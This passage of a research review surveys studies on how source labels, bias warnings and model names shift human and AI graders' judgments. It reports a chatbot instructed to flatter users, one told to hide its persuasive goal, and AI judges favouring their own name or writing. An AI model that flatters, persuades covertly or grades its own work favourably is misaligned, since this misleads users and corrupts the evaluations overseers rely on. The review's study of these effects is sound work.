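| Grok | 24.6 | 71 |

The spread looks much wider in the British survey partly because it uses a net score, which subtracts the percentage of dissatisfied users from the percentage of satisfied ones and so can range from −100 to 100. The order differs too, with Claude first in one survey and level with ChatGPT in the other. But when YouGov (2026) asked British AI users which assistant they most preferred to use, 30.0% named ChatGPT and 4.3% named Claude.

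Satisfaction also depends heavily on whether someone still uses the product. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT's score was 63.7 points higher among current users than among former users, about twice the gap between Claude and Grok in the table. Graders who know the model's name could therefore start with very different opinions of it, depending partly on which products they still use. But people choose which products to start and keep using, and the products differ in quality, so the surveys can't show whether a name would change an answer's grade.

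### Does a specialist title help?

One large experiment kept the text the same while varying which AI had supposedly written it, though it compared a product name (ChatGPT) with a job title ("AI nurse"). *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg had 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations in which somebody asked for health advice. In one, a person trying to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs, and in another, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to seek emergency care. The researchers randomly attributed the advice to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

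Readers rated the advice's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 when the advice came from the human nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI labels was not statistically significant. With about 500 people per label, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2, so a specialist title probably gave the AI no large advantage.

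Readers may still have been influenced by what they knew about the two systems. ChatGPT is familiar, while few people have used an AI nurse. If medical training raised the AI nurse's credibility and unfamiliarity lowered it, the two effects could have canceled out. To separate them, researchers would have to compare ChatGPT with a medical version of ChatGPT. The interview experiment by Chu and colleagues has a similar problem. The AI supposedly built by Meta also had far more training data, so Meta's name may have had no effect.

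The content of the advice mattered about as much as the source. Advice that matched common expectations averaged 3.46, while equally accurate advice that went against them averaged 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort than for eggs. Landrum also found that people skeptical of medical authority saw the AI nurse and the human nurse as equally competent, whereas others saw the AI nurse as much less competent. She regards this finding as exploratory, and it needs replication. If it holds up, the same title could help an AI's reputation with some graders and hurt it with others.

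### When the name has a political reputation

The closest published test of real model names is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which analyzed about 1.7 million requests that users of the social media platform X made to two chatbots to fact-check posts. People who asked Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes, were more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

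The researchers then ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. The chatbots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. But the experiment measured changes in people's beliefs, not the grades they would give the fact-checks.

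A model's political reputation may also be a poor guide to its answers. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans who rated models' answers to contentious political questions judged Grok's the most left-wing.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied what happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased against their side. Their preregistered experiment had 2,144 American participants, each of whom held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject. One was that every job an immigrant takes leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed such a belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which the researchers had instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up. The participant and ChatGPT each sent three messages.

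Beforehand, the researchers randomly split participants into four groups:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- Another group read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and aren't a definitive source on contested issues.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party's views and might subtly bias it against their own.
- The last group read the same warning, plus facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

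Participants rated how strongly they held the mistaken belief from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation. The average fell by 1.20 points in the control group but by only 0.86 among those who read the strongest warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also lowered the share of people who abandoned the belief completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning reduced persuasion among supporters of both parties, with no clear difference between them.

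The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. Mentioning Altman's politics therefore seems to have added little to the effect of the claim about ChatGPT's training data, though no group read only about Altman. The general statement about bias had almost no effect, which makes it less likely that participants resisted simply because they were told to be careful.

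ChatGPT had the same instructions for all four groups, but their conversations differed. According to another AI model's comparison of the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning argued more. They also wrote more, which suggests that they hadn't just stopped listening. ChatGPT had only three replies to deal with any extra objections, so it may have had less room to make its own case. As in other same-system experiments, some of the effect may therefore come from differences in the replies. This includes the effect on persuasiveness ratings, the measure closest to a grade, which were lower among people who had read the strongest warning (d = −0.31).

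*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found much smaller effects when people saw evidence of a chatbot's politics but no warning. The study used left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a fact-checking chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The left-leaning version drew on outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning version on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants saw examples of these outlets but no statement that the chatbot was biased. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines before and after consulting a chatbot. Participants in one experiment used both versions, while those in the other chose one.

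When a chatbot confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by about one point on a five-point scale. In the experiment where people used both chatbots, the increase was slightly larger if the chatbot shared their politics, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered more when a true headline was bad news for people's own side. In that case, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed fairly close to the middle. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

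This test doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, because the two chatbots also gave different answers. They cited different sources and had instructions to reflect different ideologies. The left-leaning one correctly labeled 88% to 91% of true headlines, compared with 80% to 86% for the right-leaning one. Both also cited established fact-checkers where possible, which may have reassured people who distrusted the other outlets.

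### An American AI and a Chinese one

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested the effect of nationality in a preregistered experiment in April 2026. They introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults as either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and each praised the model as a state-of-the-art product of American or Chinese innovation. Both chatbots were really GPT-4o.

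Before the conversation, participants rated two kinds of trust. "Human-like trust" meant believing the AI would be sincere and care about people's well-being, which is close to what psychologists call warmth. "Functionality trust" meant believing it was competent. People had less human-like trust in the Chinese AI (d = 0.26), but practically the same functionality trust in both AIs. As with the earlier warning about a manipulative chatbot, the label mainly affected people's opinion of the AI's motives.

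Participants then debated one of two claims with the chatbot, one political ("Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security") and one not ("Social Media Makes People Stupid"). The chatbot always argued against their position. On average, they moved 10.4 points toward the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot's supposed nationality didn't significantly affect how far they moved. It also didn't clearly affect how objective they thought the chatbot had been, which was the study's closest measure to a grade.

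The transcripts showed little sign of hidden resistance. Another AI model, which wasn't given the labels, rated how far each message agreed with the chatbot's side. People's messages shifted by almost exactly the same amount whether they thought they were debating an American or a Chinese AI. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, and the rate was about the same for both labels.

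### Can both results be right?

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. If the Chinese label had reduced persuasion by 28%, as the strongest political warning did, people would have moved about 3 points less. Liu and colleagues could rule out only differences larger than d = 0.28, or about 5 points based on the published figures, which is nearly half of the average movement. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, they would have needed about 1,200 participants, three times as many as they had. The transcripts are stronger evidence that the label had no effect, since they rule out differences in movement larger than d = 0.2. But they show movement only from a person's first message to their last, so a difference already present in the first message could go undetected.

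If the difference between the results is real, the most likely explanation is that a specific accusation matters more than a group label. Participants in the political experiment read that ChatGPT might favor the other party on economic issues, and then ChatGPT disagreed with them about economics. The accusation gave them a reason to doubt the arguments they were about to hear. The description of ZhengheAI contained no accusation, and it isn't obvious why a Chinese company would want to mislead Americans about whether social media makes people stupid. This fits Murray and colleagues' finding that a person's vices increase blame only when they are relevant to what the person did wrong.

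The failure of the general warning in the political experiment supports this explanation. The warning mentioned bias but didn't say whom the bias would hurt, and people who read it were just as persuaded as those who got no warning. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could see which outlets their chatbot used, but nobody told them the chatbot would mislead them, and its politics made little difference.

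Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Americans feel more hostile toward the other party than toward a distant rival country. They also note that neither of their topics involved a conflict between the United States and China, and that the label might matter more in a debate about trade or Taiwan. Familiarity could be a factor too. ChatGPT already had a reputation, and even in the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against them. Nobody had heard of ZhengheAI, so people may have had no existing suspicion of it.

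Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the AI's nationality and the accusation of bias independently. Some people would read only that an AI is Chinese, while others would also read that its training data came largely from Chinese state media. A third group would read a similar accusation about an American AI. If the accusation explains the effect, it should make both AIs less persuasive, and the Chinese label alone should have little effect. The debate would also have to cover both topics where the alleged bias is relevant and topics where it isn't.

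Interviews with Chinese users suggest that people's trust in an AI from a particular country could depend a great deal on the topic. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese-made AI, some out of national pride and others because they wanted their data to stay in China. A graduate student used the Chinese model DeepSeek because she worried that ChatGPT might pass her information to the American government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out.

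The interviews covered too few people, all from one city, to show how common such views are. They also concern which AI people choose to use, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the quality of its answers. One lawyer, however, did compare answers. He said Chinese models gave him stock replies about their government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms, which made it seem more trustworthy to him. His trust in ChatGPT on that subject may be due more to what it wrote than to its country of origin.

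## Do labels change what people detect and believe, or only their opinion of the source?

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, labeling the chatbot as Chinese lowered people's opinion of its motives but did not clearly change how much it influenced them. Neither result shows whether people can still spot a bad answer, which is a large part of why developers ask humans to check an AI's work.

When a chatbot recommends a supplement for a lump under the skin and never mentions a doctor, a grader may think the chatbot is honest or dishonest, may notice or miss the omission, and may or may not believe the supplement works. A source label could affect any one of these without affecting the others, so researchers have to measure each separately.

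### Spotting bad reasoning

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels affect people's ability to spot fallacies, such as arguing that something must be good for you because it is natural. They showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles, half of them fallacious. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5, then their confidence in that judgment on a similar scale.

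Before starting, one group read that a human had written all the comments, and another that an AI had. Two more groups read that the author was a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and the last group read nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from an AI. These are the average ratings:

| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap | Confidence about fallacious comments |
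|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 3.82 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 3.87 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.90 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.79 |

The human label raised the average score for fallacious comments by 0.95 points compared with no label, while sound comments scored about the same under every label. People who thought they were reading a human's work became worse at telling good reasoning from bad. If the label had only made them more generous, it would have raised the scores for sound comments too. The scale had room for this, since adding 0.95 points would have brought their average to 4.82, and the gap between sound and fallacious comments would have stayed at 1.47.

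This smaller gap between sound and fallacious comments is harder to correct than generosity. If graders add a point to everything, a developer can raise the pass mark by a point and get the same verdicts as before. Suppose the pass mark is 3. With no label, the average fallacious comment fails by 0.60 and the average sound one passes by 0.87. Under the human label, both pass. Raising the mark to 3.5 makes the average fallacious comment fail again, but only by 0.15, and the average sound one now passes by only 0.27. Many more individual comments would probably get the wrong verdict than with no label.

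Asking graders how sure they are wouldn't reveal the mistakes either. People who saw the human label were as confident about fallacious comments (3.79) as about sound ones (3.78). Only the group with no label was clearly less confident about the fallacious comments, by just 0.11 points.

The groups that read one of the two human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which is a saving of at most six seconds per comment. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people relied on the label instead of reading carefully. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the commenter averaged 3.69 under the human label, 2.93 under the AI label and 2.83 with no label. But participants answered the trust questions after rating the comments, so they may have trusted the commenter more under the human label partly because they had noticed fewer fallacies.

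The AI label hardly changed the ratings, which is somewhat reassuring for graders who know they are checking an AI's work. The label "human with AI assistance" was almost as harmful as "human", while "AI with human assistance" was about as harmless as "AI". In their written answers, participants tended to interpret the first as a person's ideas polished by an AI, and the second as an AI's ideas refined by a person. A chatbot's report might therefore get less scrutiny if an employee submits it under their own name.

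The difference in trust between the human and AI labels is surprisingly large, at about d = 0.85 based on the published statistics. That is more than three times the penalty that Festor and colleagues found for breakup advice. The result held among the 415 participants who correctly recalled their label, so confusion about the labels doesn't explain it. But half the comments were fallacious, which is probably more than people meet in ordinary life, and even experts often disagree about which of these comments are fallacious. The experiment needs replication before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

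### Three AI models read the same comments

Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments and labels to three AI models. This table compares the gaps between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments with those of the human participants:

| Label | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| AI | 1.28 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.49 |
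| AI with human assistance | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.23 | 0.59 |
| Human with AI assistance | 0.49 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| Human | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.78 |

People separated sound comments from fallacious ones more sharply than any of the three models when there was no label, but less sharply than all three under the human label. The models varied much less from label to label, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

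The label still had a small but significant effect across all the models and comments. All three models rated sound comments slightly lower under the AI label than under the human one, by 0.21 to 0.33 points.

People were also relatively lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models were relatively lenient toward appeals to nature and tradition. The models' average confidence was higher than people's, at about 4.0 to 4.7. Claude's confidence was slightly higher for fallacious comments than for sound ones.

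### Telling true claims from false ones

A reader can find a fallacy by studying the comment, but often can't tell whether a health post is true just by reading it. In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease prevention on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of the social media platform Weibo. Half were accurate, and half repeated rumors that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly labeled some posts with a red notice that AI had generated the content.

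The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points, and the published estimates imply that it raised the credibility of false ones by about 0.71. Without the notice, people rated accurate posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they rated false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. So the AI label removed people's ability to tell the posts apart, whereas in the fallacy experiment most of the harm to people's judgment came from the human label.

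People may treat a label as evidence when they can't check a claim themselves. The researchers suggest that people think of AI as objective, which makes a false claim somewhat more believable, but also as poor at explaining things, which makes an accurate post less believable. Each stereotype seems chosen to fit one of the results. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure of their own judgment, so they rated accurate and false posts more similarly.

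The notice raised the credibility of false food posts by 1.42 points among people who already had a relatively good opinion of AI, compared with 0.69 points among those with a relatively poor one. The researchers think favorable attitudes to AI in China could explain why their results differ from Western ones. But they used only four false posts, and the notice had a much larger effect for food than for disease, so the effect may depend heavily on the particular rumors.

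### Doctors' answers and inaccurate AI answers

Medical advice is also hard for most people to check. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used GPT-3 to answer 150 questions from a website where patients consult doctors. Four physicians judged the answers' accuracy, and the researchers counted 56% as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate. Members of the public then rated some of these answers alongside answers from the website's doctors.

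In one experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing who wrote them:

| Answer | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Called it valid |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% |

People trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. So removing the label doesn't help people notice errors they lack the knowledge to see. The comparison may be a little unfair to the doctors, since some of their answers were full of typing errors and people found them harder to understand. "Low accuracy" also included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", so not all were plainly wrong.

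In another experiment, 100 people read answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's rather than an AI's (p = 0.013), but the doctor label made no clear difference for the less accurate ones (p = 0.49). This is weak evidence of a pattern opposite to the fallacy experiment's, with the human label helping the good answers but not the bad ones. Only about 33 people saw each label, the researchers tested many outcomes, and a significant result for one kind of answer but not the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

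Shekar and colleagues also asked physicians to rate the answers, making this one of the few studies with professional graders. Six physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's answers about as highly as the doctors'. Three who did rated the AI's answers as significantly less accurate, weaker and less complete. The researchers call this a bias. However, the three had also taken part in the original evaluation, and the researchers didn't randomly assign physicians to the two groups. With so few physicians, the gap could be due to a few strict raters as much as to the label.

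### A warning that the chatbot flatters people

People can also recognize a source's faults and still be influenced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

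One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. For a third group, the banner added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw the same warning plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two warnings compared with no label, as standardized differences (d), with 95% confidence intervals for the measures of influence:

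| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

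The warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but had no statistically significant effect on how people saw their own conflict. People felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through such feelings, which a warning doesn't change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others while doubting that it is flattering them.

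The study's title is still stronger than its data, which rule out a large benefit from these warnings but not a small one. The researchers decided in advance to treat an improvement smaller than d = 0.15 as too small to matter, and to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out anything larger. Of the four results in the last two rows, only the longer warning's effect on people's intention to repair the conflict meets that standard. The other three intervals extend to improvements of 0.17 to 0.20. The longer warning's estimated effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.09) is also nearly as large as its effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (−0.11).

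### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a warning that did reduce a chatbot's influence. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured support for the policy before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran the experiment in July 2026, a week before the European Union began requiring chatbots to make clear to users that they are AI.

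One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. The third saw the same label and also read that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The third group's card named the policy the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone.

Support rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 when people also knew about the chatbot's intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label's effect was too small to matter. They had set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15). They estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the limit. Unlike the flattery study, this study provides good evidence that the label had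 almost no effect.

Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). It also made people rate the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and about 5 points colder on a scale from 0 to 100. People said they had argued back more in their heads, but they weren't significantly angrier.

The disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by about half, compared with 28% for the strongest political warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. Part of this reduction could come from how people answer surveys, since someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to admit that it did. The disclosure also revealed the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instruction to hide the goal all at once, and learning about the concealment may have mattered most.

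### Why does a plain AI label do so little?

Nearly everyone in the British experiment already knew they were talking to an AI, including 98% to 99% of those who saw no label. That explains why the label didn't matter there, but it can't explain the results of *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,601 Americans a written argument for a policy and attributed it to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the argument, so the AI label gave most readers new information.

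On average, the arguments moved readers by 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Compared with the human label, it reduced persuasion by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the arguments were. But both labels described the author as an expert, and a plain "AI" label might have made the arguments less persuasive.

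In other experiments, AI labels did reduce influence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports that people who knew from the start that AI had written a public health message found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it. If readers take in less of a labeled text, they might also miss more of its errors.

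Labels have a clearer effect on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This response is mostly sensible, because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph, whereas learning that an AI wrote an argument for a policy doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

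### Which outcomes move under which labels?

Different kinds of label seem to affect different outcomes, although researchers haven't tested every combination:

| What people read | Opinion of the source | Telling good content from bad | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI made it | Often slightly worse, but unchanged for chatbots | Little change for logic, much worse for Chinese health posts | Little change for most arguments, lower for images |
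| A human wrote it | Better | Much worse for logic, unclear for medical answers | No clear change |
| The chatbot may flatter you | Slightly worse | Not tested | No clear change |
| The chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Worse | Not tested | About half as much |

People's opinion of a source is easier to change than what they detect or believe, so a survey showing that people trusted an AI less after a warning is poor evidence that the warning protected them. The warnings that clearly reduced a chatbot's influence specified which way it would push people, and so did the political warning. "It may agree with you" also specifies a direction, but to act on it people have to doubt their own side of a quarrel, which is probably harder than doubting a stranger's case for a policy.

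People who are harder to persuade also aren't necessarily better at finding errors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to use facts and evidence, and didn't test whether participants who knew its intent rejected its weak arguments more than its strong ones. Those participants may have discounted every argument equally, which would make them bad graders of an honest answer. To find out, researchers could have a chatbot mix sound and fallacious arguments, disclose its intent to half the participants, and test whether that half rates the two kinds further apart than the other half does.

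## Would AI judges avoid the bias?

AI judges now do much of the grading that people used to do, but this doesn't remove label effects. Haverals and Martin found that labels affected AI models' judgments of literary style more than people's, and other researchers have found that model names, nationalities and even filenames can change AI judges' grades. An AI judge may also see a label that names it as the author of the answer it is grading, which rarely happens to human graders.

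### Blog posts under false names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write short blog posts for the same ten titles. All three models then judged the 30 posts with no model names attached, with the true names, and with two sets of false names. They chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

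The name "Claude" helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it, whichever model had written it. This table gives the percentage of Claude's and Gemini's votes that went to their own posts:

| Name on the judge's own posts | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude | 60.0 | 51.4 |
| ChatGPT | 54.2 | – |
| Gemini | 18.5 | 11.3 |

The share of Gemini's votes that went to its own posts fell from 45% to 11% when those posts carried its name. Claude voted for its own posts nearly as often under ChatGPT's name as under its own. The names' reputations therefore seem to have mattered more than whether a name was the judge's own. But changing one post's name also changed its rivals' names. When Claude's posts carried the name "Gemini", for example, ChatGPT's carried the name "Claude", which probably took some votes away from Claude's posts.

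Across all the judges, votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings moved by at most 12 points out of 100. A small change in ratings can produce a large change in votes if the posts are close in quality. Informativeness ratings moved the most, and conciseness ratings hardly moved.

The paper uses only ten titles and one post per model for each, so a few unusual posts could account for much of the result. It also reports no significance tests, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

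The name "Claude" may not help with every judge either. In a small 2026 experiment, three open-weight models decided whether to accept identical pieces of code or send them for testing. Qwen3.6 was most lenient toward Claude names and strictest toward Qwen names, at least with instructions in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss was most lenient toward OpenAI names. The three judges did not share a ranking of the names, which is evidence against the idea that AI models have all learned the same opinion of one another.

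### Favoring one's own writing or one's own name

An AI judge might give its own answers high grades because they are good. It might also prefer the style or ideas it would have produced itself, even when it sees no author's name. Or it might give a higher grade to any answer with its own name on it, even if a rival wrote it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate these explanations with a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences about events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. They then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the sentences came from a shared list, no model could recognize its own phrasing. But the models' choices differed enough that a simple program could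 identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average rating than other models' selections. Much of this gap reflected quality. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although another analysis of all ten judges found no significant preference.

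The researchers next described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and all ten judges gave higher average ratings with it. Since the labels didn't name any model, reputation can't explain the difference.

The effect was smaller for 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points and the novelty grade by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility grade by 0.12, whereas a simple halo effect would have raised that grade too.

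Actual authorship made no significant difference to the proposals' grades (0.01 points overall). However, the design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers paired proposals that the judge had already given similar blind grades. Any preference for its own writing would have affected those blind grades too, and so largely dropped out of the comparison. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that authorship doesn't matter, though it is good evidence that the label does.

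### The same document with different filenames

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested newer models in two preregistered studies. In the first, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four documents and varied only the filename, which was either neutral or named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey or Chen as the source. Each judge rated every version 152 times.

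Popov predicted that AI names would lower the scores and that judges would favor their own company's name over its rivals'. Compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", AI names lowered the scores from GPT by 0.09 points and from Gemini by 0.20, but raised those from Claude by 0.12. Only Gemini favored its own name over its rivals', by 0.05 points. GPT and Claude gave slightly lower scores to documents with their own names.

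The study had an 80% chance of detecting average differences as small as 0.02 to 0.06 points, depending on the comparison. But that precision applies only to these four documents, and the effects differed greatly between them. Compared with rivals' names, Claude's own name lowered the score Claude gave part of a popular book by 0.56 points and raised the score Claude gave a sample exam answer by 0.75. The average across the four documents was −0.10, with a published standard error of 0.02. Treating the documents as a sample of possible documents raises that standard error to about 0.3.

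The second study is more informative because it used 90 texts, which the three companies' models had written from 30 briefs. These are the effects on each judge's scores, in points out of 10:

| Judge | Its own family's writing, with no name | Its own name instead of a rival's, on that writing | AI names instead of human names, on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
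| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

The first column compares each score with the score expected from the judge's strictness and the other judges' opinions of the writer. GPT and Gemini favored their own family's writing much more than their own names, while Claude marked its own family's writing down. Claude's name had no detectable effect on the scores it gave. This study could reliably detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.08 points for names and 0.17 to 0.28 for writing.

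One reason that "from Claude" had less effect than "your own selection" may be that a judge doesn't always connect its name with itself. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with positive words on the public website. The association disappeared through the programming interface, where the model had no instructions stating its identity. It returned when the researchers told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT. When they told the model it was Gemini, it favored Gemini's name instead.

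These false identities also affected more practical judgments. Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate job candidates who had praised a particular model, as well as security software and medical chatbots that ran on a particular model. In 20 of 24 tests, the judge rated the option associated with its assigned identity higher. For example, GPT-4o rated a medical chatbot that ran on GPT safer than one that ran on Gemini (4.77 against 4.61) when told it was ChatGPT, but rated the Gemini version safer (5.12 against 4.57) when told it was Gemini. Popov also used a programming interface, so his judges may not have recognized their own names, though newer models may be better at recognizing theirs.

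### People, AIs and nationalities

Labelling a text only as written by a person or by an AI can have very small effects on AI judges. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten descriptions of the source, producing 192,000 ratings. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer.

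Attributing the statements to an AI lowered agreement by less than one percentage point in three of the models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini. Attributing them to "a person" shifted each model's ratings slightly in the same direction as the AI label did, so the difference between the human and AI labels was even smaller.

Nationality had larger effects. When the author was described as "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2 points on average compared with no source. On international relations it fell by 24.4 points, while Grok 2's fell by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's 4.5-point fall wasn't statistically significant. A University of Zurich press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, mentions drops of up to 75% for DeepSeek on subjects such as Taiwan, but drops that large are far from typical.

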